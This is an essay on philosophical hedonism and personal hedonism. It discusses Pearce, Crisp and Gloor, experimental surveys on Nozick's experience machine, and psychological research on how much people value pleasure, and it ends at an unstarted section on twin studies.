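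The British philosopher David Pearce defends hedonism with a thought experiment in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his forum posts. Suppose experimenters use brain electrodes, conditioning and indoctrination to make a man find paperclips supremely valuable. He then takes drugs that block dopamine and the brain's opioids, and paperclips stop mattering to him. He realizes that they seemed valuable only because they were linked to his brain's pleasure and pain centres. Agony and bliss, by contrast, do not depend on a link to any object. Pearce concludes that pleasure and pain are the world's built-in measure of value, and that everything else gets its value from them.

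The drugs show that caring about paperclips depends on certain brain systems. They might also make a mother stop caring about her child, but that would not mean she had only ever cared about her own pleasure. Her caring could depend on those systems and still be about her child, just as we depend on our eyes to see trees.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested to Pearce instead that happiness seems desirable in itself because the mind mistakes its own motivation for a property of the feeling. Pearce answered that drugs can produce bliss without desire, or desire without pleasure. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, but it undermines the story about paperclips, because if people can desire things without pleasure, a goal's appeal does not have to come from pleasure.

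Some people are drawn to hedonism because it is simple. Sinhababu compares goodness with water. Chemists concluded that water is H₂O without testing all the water in the world, because this is simpler than supposing that two different things always occur together. If pleasure is the only good that a reliable process has discovered, we might likewise conclude that goodness is pleasure. But this conclusion relies on the earlier argument that no other source of moral belief is reliable. Without that argument, we have a long list of apparent goods, and hedonism is simple only because it leaves most of them out.

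Gloor suspects that simplicity appeals mainly to people who already believe in a morality that is true for everyone. Because people's intuitions differ so much, a theory everyone could accept would have to ignore most of those intuitions, and a theory with only one value looks like a good candidate. Someone asking only what she herself cares about does not have this reason to prefer a simple theory.

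### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp also tries to show that the supposed rivals to pleasure are worth little on their own. He describes a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and behaves admirably, but enjoys none of it. He doubts that her life is of any value to her. Many people would agree, but this may show only that a good life needs some pleasure, not that pleasure is the only thing that makes it good.

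Crisp devised a well-known objection to hedonism. A soul in heaven chooses between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, and the life of an oyster. The oyster's only pleasure is mild, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can last as long as the soul likes. If more pleasure is always better, a long enough oyster life should beat Haydn's. In his later defence of hedonism, Crisp answers that pleasures need not add up in this way. A reader might say that no amount of cold lemonade could make up for losing *Pride and Prejudice*, because she enjoys its wit and characters more than she could ever enjoy a drink.

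But suppose an angel could alter the soul so that it wanted the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's. Crisp accepts that the oyster's life would then be better for that soul. He claims only that hedonism is reasonable. His hedonism is only about what is good for a person, so it is compatible with people having goals other than pleasure and with some things, such as beauty, being valuable without being good for anyone.

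### Two ways to read "pleasure is good"

Gloor's main objection is that "pleasure is good" can express two different claims. The first is that, other things equal, pleasure is always unobjectionable and we often come to desire it. Hardly anyone disputes this. The second is that, other things equal, we should pursue pleasure "with an optimizing mindset". This implies that failing to value any pleasure is a mistake, that no state without pleasure is desirable in itself, and that more pleasure is always better than less. Gloor thinks that introspection supports only the first claim.

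Suppose a woman is lying in a hot bath. She can tell by attending to how it feels that it is pleasant and that she has nothing against it. But she can't learn this way whether she should take a second job to pay for a bigger bath, or whether the hour she spent at her dying mother's bedside, which contained no pleasure, was worthless in itself. To answer those questions, she has to think about how she wants to live.

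Gloor offers himself as a counterexample to the stronger claim. If only his own life were at stake, he would choose a short, easy life over a happy one that lasted millions of years but took very hard work to get. He does work hard for other people and for relationships that mean something to him. He sees no reason to think pleasure feels different to him than to a hedonist.

His distinction is a good answer to anyone who claims to establish hedonism from experience alone, but Sinhababu does not quite do that. He thinks introspection shows things getting better as pleasure increases, which is part of the stronger claim. But he has a separate reason for trusting no other value, which is that he considers every other source of moral belief unreliable.

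Gloor has a different objection to this argument. Sinhababu assumes that somebody is wrong in every moral disagreement, which is true only if there are objective moral facts. If a brother and sister disagree about whether to live for pleasure, and each is deciding only what matters to them, neither has to be mistaken. Widespread disagreement then wouldn't be evidence of widespread error. Sinhababu knows that some philosophers reject this assumption and sets their views aside, so his argument can persuade only people who already believe in objective morality. In the PhilPapers survey, 62.1% of philosophers leaned towards moral realism, and most of them evidently are not hedonists.

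### Whose intuitions?

Gloor thinks some intelligent people find the stronger claim obvious because they commit the typical mind fallacy, assuming that other people's minds work like their own. In his account, a hedonist who feels pleasure also feels strongly drawn to pursue it, takes this attraction to be part of the pleasure itself, and concludes that anyone who resists it must be confused. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about Pearce. In HedWeb's collection, Pearce replies that he very much doubts he is special, so his own pleasure and pain must reveal how value works in general. But other people report valuing different things, which is a reason to think he might be unusual in this respect.

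A hedonist can make the same charge against people who feel that truth matters for its own sake, since they may be just as quick to assume that everybody would agree on reflection. Nozick wrote about what "we" want besides experiences, but roughly one philosopher in eight would enter his experience machine. Sinhababu could add that a majority can be mistaken, as Homer's audience apparently was about the servant women. He expects hedonism to feel wrong even to people who accept it, just as an optical illusion persists after we learn how it works.

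I think this exchange of accusations hurts whichever side makes a claim about everyone.

Pearce claims that everyone who rejects hedonism after careful thought is mistaken, which is much harder to defend than Gloor's claim that some of them are not. A critic who insists that every hedonist would want outside goals after enough thought faces the same difficulty as Pearce. Gloor also assumes that pleasure feels the same to hedonists and their critics, which needs evidence because people might differ in how intensely they feel it.

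### Hedonism as a personal choice

Gloor does not want to talk anyone out of hedonism. He argues that even if there are no objective moral facts, people can adopt it as their own answer to what to live for. Such a personal hedonist would gladly enter the experience machine but would not expect every thoughtful person to follow. Gloor distinguishes this from hedonism as a form of altruism, which also aims at the most pleasure for others. A hedonistic altruist need not override what other people want from life. She would rely on her hedonism mainly where their goals are vague, or when deciding whether to create new happy beings.

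One of his thought experiments separates the two attitudes. Two lovers promised to search for each other all their lives, but each gave up after ten years, believing the other dead. They are now queuing a few kilometres apart for experience machines that will give each a perfect reunion with a simulated partner. You can tell them the truth, which would delay their reunion but make it real. A man who would gladly take the simulation himself might still hesitate to let them go in without knowing the truth. He would then be a personal hedonist about his own life only if he did not care about the lovers for their own sake.

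Someone who treats hedonism as a personal choice doesn't need to prove it, but he loses one way of defending it, since he can no longer tell his sister that she is wrong to care about the truth. She can still point out that he has his facts wrong, for example if he expects a life of parties to make him happy, or that his stated view doesn't explain why he cries at funerals. He may then revise his view, or decide that the tears are a habit he does not endorse.

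### Do the arguments change anyone?

There is little direct evidence on whether arguments make people hedonists or only help them defend what they already felt. Sinhababu notes that people who feel justified in eating meat readily believe that the animals don't suffer much, and that such beliefs are often rationalizations. A philosopher's belief for or against hedonism could be one too. As a group, philosophers who took the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020 changed little on most questions. But the 2009 survey did not ask about well-being, and individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out in group totals.

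Accepting an argument may also not change what a person wants. Mill still believed that happiness was the purpose of life when the prospect of achieving his reforms gave him no joy. A father who reads that his love for his daughter is a product of natural selection does not usually love her less.

Argument seems more likely to affect endorsement. A man who has always cared mainly about how his days feel may be ashamed of it because he thinks a serious person should want more. If he reads Crisp and decides his view is reasonable, he may stop being ashamed. He wants the same things as before, but now endorses wanting them. A woman with the same desires might read about Phoebe, notice how angry she is on Phoebe's behalf, and realize she had cared about more than pleasure all along.

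Gloor's history suggests that events can matter more than either kind of reading. In a discussion of his essay, he wrote that a year earlier he would have entered the experience machine without hesitation. He explained that particular relationships were then only a very small part of his identity, and that he liked his friends, which is not the same as loving someone.

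## Would people choose perfect experiences over contact with the world?

Gloor's answer to the experience machine changed within a year. In surveys, the share of people who favour entering has ranged from 16% to 68%, depending on how researchers describe the machine and what they ask. This matters because Nozick's argument starts from the claim that most people would refuse.

Nozick revised his description of the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines. People who enter forget that they did, so the knowledge can't spoil the fun, and a random device can supply surprises. Nozick also did not want readers to compare the machine with a life of torture, since almost anyone might prefer the machine to torture.

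### From refusing to caring about something else

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out what may be the best version of the argument against hedonism. Simplified, the argument has four steps, and each can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Life in the machine would feel much better than real life. | Nozick stipulates this, but people may not believe it. |
| Most reasonable people would still refuse, even setting aside their duties to others. | The share who refuse depends on the wording, and people may be unable to set their duties aside. |
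| The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake. | They may dislike change, distrust the machine or be unwilling to leave their families. |
| The best explanation of their caring about reality is that reality is good for people in itself, so hedonism about well-being is false. | Most people can care about the wrong things. |

The last step is the most ambitious, because it moves from what people value to what is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wealth, which most people value, though it doesn't follow that someone indifferent to money is mistaken.

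An argument against personal hedonism needs fewer steps than one against Prudential Hedonism. A woman is not a personal hedonist if she refuses the machine because of something other than how her life will feel. That thing doesn't have to be good for her or be contact with reality. Suppose she refuses because her son needs her. A philosopher of well-being has to discard her answer, since the question was what would be best for her, but it is good evidence that she has a goal outside herself. Much of the research on the machine treats concern for other people as a distortion, which makes sense for testing Prudential Hedonism but much less sense for finding out what people care about.

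### How many refuse, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. In *Nozick's experience machine* (2018), Hindriks and Douven used a shorter description, and 71% of their participants refused to plug in.

Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill instead of the machine, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. This may be partly because people are used to pills, but the pill also leaves its user in the world. A novelist who takes it can still write her novel and have dinner with her real friends, though she will feel better about both than the facts warrant. She might accept the pill and refuse the machine because she wants to write the book, so the higher acceptance rate is weak evidence that people would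 give up outside goals for pleasure.

Weijers asked his students to explain their choices. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused gave reasons that conflicted with the terms of the thought experiment, such as the worry that the machine will break down. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Someone who worries about a breakdown may care only about pleasure and doubt that the machine will deliver it. In Nozick's 1974 version, people leave the tank every two years to choose their next experiences, and another 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". A personal hedonist could make this complaint too.

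Weijers attributed the responses of a further 10% to an overactive imagination because they gave reasons such as the machine being scary or unnatural. This seems hasty, since the artificiality of life in the machine was one of Nozick's reasons for staying out. Someone who calls it "unnatural" may just dislike electrodes, or may mean that nothing in there would be real.

In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers follow the instructions of Nozick's thought experiment better than laypeople do. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople either ignored the terms or imagined things that Nozick had not described. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and another wrote that a girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers' answers were also only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's from one version of the machine to another.

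A hedonist could still explain some of these refusals. The thought of leaving one's family is painful now, and people often give up a larger pleasure to avoid a small pain, as when they put off going to the dentist. But the pain would end as soon as the machine erased the memory of the choice, and the philosopher would then seem to have a happy husband and son. If the philosopher still refused after thinking this through, the simplest explanation is that the real husband and son matter.

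### Learning that you are already inside

People also tend to stick with what they have. They keep a car they would not buy today, or vote for whoever already holds the office. Psychologists call this tendency status quo bias when it is inappropriate. It could lead someone with no particular interest in reality to refuse perfect experiences simply because she already lives in the real world.

Adam Kolber suggested a way to check in 1994, which is to reverse the choice. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should want to leave on learning that they have been inside one all along. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, put this to students, with 24 in each group, and told each group something different about the life outside. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported these results:

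| What students learned about their real life | Share who would leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

In another version, De Brigard told participants that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay. He concluded that people are averse to abandoning the life they have had so far, whether real or virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also mentions aversion to risk and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

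Summaries sometimes give the 13% figure without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. Three of the 24 students chose prison over a pleasant illusion, perhaps more than one would expect if nobody cared about reality. The Monaco result is better evidence for De Brigard's argument, since half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. But De Brigard did not ask any of his groups Nozick's original question, so the comparison relies on other researchers' samples.

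If people favor whatever life they already have, De Brigard's reversed scenario gave students a reason to stay in the machine that might hide a real preference for reality. Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether by asking students about a stranger, Boris, who has just discovered that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one permanently, after which he will forget the choice and believe that he is in reality. Of roughly 80 students, 54.5% thought he should choose the machine.

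Weijers developed this version in steps and measured the effect of each. Tidying up Nozick's description, while still asking people about themselves, raised support for the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and splitting the stranger's past between the two lives added another 12. Status quo bias in the strict sense may therefore explain less of the difference than the tidier description does, although choosing for a stranger probably also weakens the bias.

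The students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring his family and friends. Someone could sincerely recommend the machine to Boris but refuse it herself because she has promised to look after her father. Weijers concludes only that his scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories that only experience makes a life go well. It provides even less evidence about how many people are personal hedonists.

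### Is it reality that people miss, or each other?

In 2011, the philosopher Basil Smith criticised De Brigard for using small, all-student samples and for saying too little about how he ran his experiments. Smith also thought the experiments failed to separate a general bias towards the status quo from attachment to particular relationships. A student who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows and has to start again among strangers, so she may stay to keep those relationships.

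Smith ran his own surveys of people from varied backgrounds in two countries. When he stressed that leaving meant starting a new life, 71% preferred to stay, compared with 59% in De Brigard's results. He also tried a version in which people's familiar lives would be recreated outside. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may have exaggerated the apparent status quo bias in De Brigard's results, but thinks some bias would remain.

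In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers tested the importance of relationships. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine that in 2062 someone offers them a permanent place in a machine that serves only one person. They would meet enhanced versions of their favourite people there, but nobody real. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. Another 101 people read the same story with the added detail that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and could no longer be contacted. Of this group, 68% said they should accept.

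People therefore seem to stay out of the machine in large part because of other people. A hedonist can explain part of the change, because staying behind alone would be lonely and make reality less pleasant. But the description already promised anyone who entered vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with all their favourite people, so a participant who believed it and cared only about enjoyment would have accepted both offers. Those who would accept only the second seem to have wanted their actual friends, and 32% of the second group would still have stayed out.

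This also raises a doubt about the word "bias". A man who would not swap his wife for a slightly wittier and kinder woman prefers the status quo, but few people would call him irrational. If De Brigard's students felt the same way about the people they had known inside the machine, then some of them chose to stay because they were loyal to those people. Even if those people did not exist, such loyalty would not show that the students cared only about how their own lives felt.

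Smith objected more generally that someone filling in a questionnaire is not in the state of mind of a person who really faces the machine. He is probably right that surveys can't predict what people would do in that situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people who are not under pressure may judge more rationally. A calm answer is also arguably more useful than a frightened one for learning what people endorse, provided they have given the question more than a moment's thought.

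### When both lives feel the same

Rach Cosker-Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Weijers offered Boris a far more enjoyable life in the machine. Someone who recommends the machine might still believe that contact with reality is good for Boris, but think that so much extra pleasure is worth more. Cosker-Rowland calls this view Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism. It fits De Brigard's results, in which many more people would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

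To test it, Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and would know this before he chose. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant, despite what they had read.

Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious mistake. Cosker-Rowland replies that participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Hedonists forced to choose would also have picked each life about equally often, but the actual split was far from even.

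Weijers and Nicholls have a better objection, which they call the freebie problem. Suppose a shop offers two identical coats at the same price, and one has a lottery ticket in the pocket. Almost everyone would take the coat with the ticket, even people who are nearly sure the ticket is worthless. In the same way, someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure makes life go well should still choose reality for Boris, because he would lose no pleasure and reality might turn out to matter. Weijers and Nicholls conclude that a good test has to make people give up some pleasure to get reality. They suggest asking people to rate two finished lives from 1 to 10, one very happy and spent in a machine, the other slightly happy and real.

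Their objection weakens the case against Prudential Hedonism, since people are unsure what makes a life go well. It would have less force if the researchers asked people what they wanted for themselves. A woman may not know which theory of well-being is correct and still know that she would mind if her friends were only pretending to like her. Most of Cosker-Rowland's participants also explained that reality matters in itself, which suggests they didn't value it only as they would a free lottery ticket. The study can't show how much pleasure they would give up for reality, and the first Boris experiment suggests that for many people there is a limit.

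### A machine with nothing in it but pleasure

Someone who enters Nozick's machine need not be a hedonist. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (2021), Kelly Inglis points out that Nozick's machine offers a rich life of experiences, possibly including the chance to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. A mathematician in the machine could perhaps prove a real theorem. She might enter to get more time to think, and be willing to suffer for the proof.

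Inglis proposed a machine that provides a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world. In her story, every sentient being is plugged into one. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes.

The change separates people whom Nozick's machine puts together:

| What a person cares about in the end | Nozick's machine | A machine that gives only pleasure |
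|---|---|---|
| How pleasant their own life feels | Enter | Enter |
| Having a rich variety of experiences, pleasant or not | Enter | May refuse |
| Something beyond their own experience | May refuse | May refuse |

This assumes that everyone trusts the machines and that life in Nozick's feels better than ordinary life. The people in the middle row don't care whether their experiences are real, but they would be appalled to exchange them all for one endless pleasant feeling. They are not hedonists, but they would answer Nozick's question the same way hedonists do. If many of the people who accept his machine belong in this row, the acceptance rates overstate the number of hedonists.

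Inglis's low figure doesn't cleanly measure personal hedonism either. She asked about the whole world's future, which is a question about hedonist axiology. A personal hedonist might not care what happens to everyone else, or might dislike a world where no one is left to repair the machines. Inglis put everyone in the machine to keep moral concerns out, since no one would be left needing help. But people expect moral rules to apply to everyone, so a question about everyone may have led them to think about morality. Some may also have imagined the high as boring or disgusting, although by definition it would feel wonderful. The result would be easier to interpret if Inglis had also offered the same machine to one person at a time.

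### Choosing the option that makes you less happy

Researchers can ask similar questions without an experience machine. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had participants choose on behalf of people whose beliefs differed from reality. 22% treated the other person's welfare as depending only on what that person believed, 42% treated it as independent of belief, and 29% cared about both belief and reality. The 22% most resemble people who would put a stranger in the machine.

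The economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues surveyed 2,699 people about even more ordinary decisions in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012). The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One scenario offered a choice between a job that paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep, and one that paid $140,000 and allowed about six. For each scenario, many respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

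On average, people's choices matched what they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The disagreements mostly went in one direction. Among Cornell students who expected one of two jobs to make them happier, 23% expected this of the job with more sleep but chose the one with more money, and only 1% did the reverse. The gap was wider when students chose between following a passion and a more practical career: 35% expected the passion to make them happier but chose the practical career, and 3% did the opposite. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of answers conflicted, so the method itself does not seem to produce the disagreements.

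The researchers also asked the students how each option would affect other parts of their lives. Expected happiness predicted their choices far better than any of these. By itself it accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other aspects raised this only to 41%. The most important of the others were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. The other aspects mattered more in big decisions. In the career scenario, happiness alone accounted for 24% of the variation, and adding the others raised this to 37%.

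These results suggest that people don't always pursue their own happiness, but don't usually sacrifice it either. In most of the scenarios, a personal hedonist and a typical respondent would have made the same choice. The results are also weaker evidence against personal hedonism than the percentages suggest. A student who chooses the practical career may hope to avoid later worry, which a question about happiness may not fully capture. A sense of purpose and a sense of control are also partly feelings. The family's happiness is the clearest outside goal on the list, and it had an effect even after the researchers accounted for the student's own expected happiness.

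Few people seem to choose the less happy option out of confusion. When Benjamin and his colleagues asked the students, only 7% said any such choices had been mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them.

### What a refusal shows about endorsement

Suppose Anna and Maria both refuse the experience machine. Anna wants to enter but is terrified of the tank, and she is annoyed with herself for being afraid. If a doctor offered to cure the fear, she would accept and then climb in. Maria refuses because of her son. A drug that made her stop loving him would let her enter without distress, but she would refuse that too, because she doesn't want to become someone who could leave him. A survey that recorded only whether people would enter the machine would not distinguish Anna's reason from Maria's.

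In Frankfurt's terms, Anna does not endorse the desire that keeps her out of the machine, whereas Maria does. The experiments on status quo bias and distrust of the machine suggest that many refusals are like Anna's. The answers about husbands, sons and girlfriends look more like Maria's, although nobody asked those participants whether they would give up their attachments if they could. An inclination to stick with one's present life could be of either kind, since one person may regard it as timidity and another as loyalty to the people who have shared that life.

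Nozick thought we would refuse a life of perfect experiences partly because we want to be a certain sort of person. In a passage that *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* quotes, he writes that someone floating in a tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty. If he is right, some people refuse because they couldn't endorse being the person in the tank, however much that person was enjoying it.

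Benjamin and colleagues came closest to measuring endorsement. Besides asking people to predict their choice, they asked many respondents which option they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28% of cases, so people's predictions of their own choices are an unreliable guide to what they endorse. But when the researchers used the choices people wanted to make instead of the ones they predicted, things other than happiness still helped explain the answers. So people's interest in purpose or family was not just a temptation they would rather be without.

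Accepting the machine doesn't show whether someone is a hedonist any more clearly than refusing it does. Someone who has lived for years with severe pain might enter because she can no longer bear it, and deeply regret leaving her research unfinished. She still cares about the research for its own sake, and would go back to it if a doctor found a treatment. A personal hedonist in her place would also enter, but would have nothing to regret.

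## Which people put pleasure first?

In Weijers's 2018 survey, 42% of 140 Americans thought that entering an experience machine would be best for them. The survey also gives the most direct evidence about who those people are. Weijers asked participants about their personality, life satisfaction, happiness, depression, health, disabilities, relationships, dependants, politics and religion. He also asked how familiar they were with games and virtual reality, and measured their need for closure, which is a preference for order, predictability and definite answers.

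In his main analysis, people were more likely to favour entering if they were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed for more of the past week, or scored high on closed-mindedness. That last label is a little harsh, since the questionnaire items are about disliking questions with many possible answers, getting irritated by a lone dissenter, and rarely consulting others before forming a view. Weijers suggested that they might instead measure a preference for simplicity and certainty. Personality, health and having dependants were not among the predictors.

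The effects look large. Each extra point of interest in virtual reality multiplied the odds of refusing by 0.63. The average participant had a 58% chance of refusing, or odds of 58 to 42 (1.38). One more point of interest lowers the odds to 1.38 × 0.63 = 0.87, a chance of about 47%. One more step on the depression question would lower the chance to about 44%.

But Weijers warned that he was "fishing" and had not yet corrected for the number of characteristics he tested. If a researcher tests forty irrelevant characteristics at the usual 5% threshold, about two will seem to matter by chance. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With that correction, the result for virtual reality (p = 0.005) would remain significant only if he had run ten tests or fewer, and the other two results only if he had run no more than two. In Weijers's second survey, which used a scenario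 where family and friends had already left for machines of their own, neither depression nor interest in virtual reality clearly predicted the answer.

Even if the three results are real, they are weak evidence about personal hedonism. People who like virtual reality may find the machine less frightening, and depressed people may want relief while still caring about what they would leave behind.

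### Pleasure as one value among ten

Much larger studies have asked people how important pleasure is to them. This is a weaker test of hedonism than asking whether anything else matters, and almost everyone who rates pleasure highly also rates other things highly.

Most of these studies use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values are easy to pursue together and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Hedonism lies between achievement and stimulation, which is the desire for novelty and excitement. Tradition and conformity are on the opposite side.

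Schwartz has measured these values in two ways. In his original survey, people rate 56 items from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). One of the items for hedonism is pleasure, explained as the gratification of desires. In the later portrait questionnaires, people read short descriptions of someone and say how much that person is like them. The European Social Survey uses two portraits for hedonism, one of a person who likes to have a good time and to "spoil" themselves, and one of a person who looks for every chance to have fun.

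Epicurus, who praised plain food such as bread and water, would probably have scored low on both portraits, since they describe fun and indulgence rather than calm or freedom from pain.

Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings, because some people rate everything as important. After this adjustment, a woman who gives every value a 6 scores zero for hedonism, while a man who gives pleasure a 6 and most other things a 3 scores nearly three. The result shows how pleasure ranks against a person's other values, but not why they hold those values. A personal hedonist could sincerely rate loyalty to friends at 7 because friends are his main source of pleasure, and the questionnaire would not distinguish him from someone who is loyal for his friends' sake.

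Pleasure usually ranks in the middle of people's values. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations with schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54. Benevolence (care for the people one is close to), self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) consistently ranked highest. Power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest, and hedonism fell in between, along with security, conformity and achievement.

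### Age, religion and sex

GESIS, a German social science institute, has published correlations between values and other characteristics for 54,673 people in 29 countries who took part in the sixth round of the European Social Survey. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.

| | Hedonism | Benevolence | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | −0.29 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
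| **Religiosity** | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| **Years of education** | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| **Voluntary work** | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Of the factors in the table, age is the most strongly related to hedonism, but it accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people (the square of 0.29). *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who took an online quiz to find out which Star Wars character they resembled. Hedonism declined steadily with age, while self-direction and stimulation stayed fairly level for most of adulthood, whereas in the European data stimulation declined as much as hedonism did. The quiz attracted mostly young people, with an average age of 27.5, so its results for older people are less certain.

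Both studies compared people of different ages at roughly the same time, so they can't show that people become less hedonistic as they age. People born in the 1950s may always have cared less about fun. Gvirtz and colleagues mention earlier evidence that Millennials emphasize hedonism more than other generations do. The European scores also measure hedonism relative to a person's other values, so a grandmother may enjoy a party as much as she did at twenty and still score lower because she now cares more about tradition.

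Religion is the other consistent predictor. *Values and religiosity* (Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle, 2004) combined 21 samples from 15 countries, totalling 8,551 people. More religious people gave hedonism less weight in every sample, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.49 and a weighted average of −0.30. None of the other nine values had a stronger negative relationship with religiosity. The European figure is half as large, perhaps because the European survey asked a single question about religiosity, or because many of the 2004 samples were students and teachers.

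Religions may teach people to distrust pleasure, or people who love pleasure may drift away from religion. Saroglou and colleagues recognise that influence could run in either direction. A believer's low score for hedonism also doesn't rule out personal hedonism. A monk who gives up wine and sex for eternal bliss would score near the bottom, but he is still a personal hedonist if his own bliss is all he ultimately wants.

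Sex makes little difference. *Sex differences in value priorities*, by Schwartz and Rubel, reports that men consistently gave hedonism more importance than women did in 127 samples from 70 countries. But the typical gap across the ten values studied was only 0.15 standard deviations, and the largest, for power, was 0.32. With a gap of 0.15, a randomly chosen man would outscore a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time.

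### Countries, and suspicion of happiness

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values take priority. They used three datasets that each measured values differently, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They rejected strong claims about culture's power to determine what people value, which gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that some cultures are much more devoted to pleasure than others.

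National averages also can't show that one country is more hedonistic than another. According to GESIS, the items in the European questionnaire relate to the underlying values in much the same way everywhere, but people in some countries agree with particular items more readily than their values would predict. "Spoiling" oneself may sound harmless in one language and selfish in another. Comparisons within a country, such as those by age, are still sound.

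Countries may differ in whether people think they should be as happy as possible. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys and colleagues (2025) drew on respondents from 61 countries and concluded that societies whose members try to maximize happiness tend to be Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). Most experience machine experiments used people from such societies, so they may overstate how attractive a life of maximum happiness is to people elsewhere.

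Someone who does not want to be as happy as possible may believe that happiness is dangerous or that it is shallow. A man who avoids great joy because he expects misfortune to follow is still trying to protect how his life feels. He could be a cautious personal hedonist, and might relax if he were convinced that nothing bad would happen. A woman who thinks a life spent on happiness is shallow wants something else from life, so a guarantee against misfortune would not change her mind. Both might get the same score on a questionnaire about how much happiness they want.

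### Seeking pleasure and seeking meaning

Other psychologists ask people why they do things. Veronika Huta and Richard Ryan devised a scale for this, which *Measuring hedonia and eudaimonia as motives for activities* describes. Five items cover hedonic motives, such as "seeking pleasure", and four cover eudaimonic motives (from *eudaimonia*, Greek for living well), such as seeking to develop the best in oneself. People rate each item from 1 to 7. Huta and Ryan wanted to separate what people pursue from how well their lives turn out, since someone can seek pleasure constantly and get very little of it.

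One person can score high on both sets of items. For example, a surgeon may operate because she believes in the work and spend her evenings looking for fun. Her high hedonic score would show that pleasure is one of her motives, but not that it is what she ultimately cares about.

Christopher Peterson, Nansook Park and Martin Seligman's Orientations to Happiness scale contains an item that is closer to a philosophical claim. *A New Factor "Otherism" Added to the Hedonic and Eudaimonic Motives*, which uses both scales in China, quotes it as "For me, a pleasurable life is a good life". This is still weaker than Prudential Hedonism, because someone can agree with it and also think that a hard life of discovery is good. The scale also measures meaning, for which the same study quotes the item "My life serves a higher purpose", and engagement, the wish to lose oneself in an activity.

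High scores for meaning don't clearly show that a person has goals outside themselves either. Developing the best in oneself is about one's own life, and a person could want it mainly for the good feeling of self-respect. The Chinese researchers added a third factor, which they called otherism, to Huta and Ryan's scale. Translation can also make the pleasure items ambiguous. Psychologists preparing a Polish version realised that "seeking enjoyment" might suggest achieving a goal, which is not specific to either motive.

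People who move away from hedonism may keep their interest in pleasure and add other aims to it, much as the grandmother may have done. *A growing concern for meaning* compares 362 people at different stages of ego development, a theory about how people's understanding of themselves and others becomes more complex. Eudaimonic motives averaged 5.30 at the earliest stages and 5.85 at the latest, while hedonic motives were similar, at 5.25 and 5.08. The earliest group had only 28 people and the latest 41, and because the study compared different people, it doesn't show that anyone changed.

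Psychologists sometimes call people with strong hedonic motives "hedonists", which can make findings about them sound more relevant to philosophical hedonism than they are. *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists?* attributes the gap in happiness to conflicting goals and mixed emotions. If their goals conflict, these hedonists probably care about more than pleasure. Seeking pleasure could also correlate with unhappiness because unhappy people look for relief, as the depressed participants in Weijers's survey may have done.

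### What twins can show

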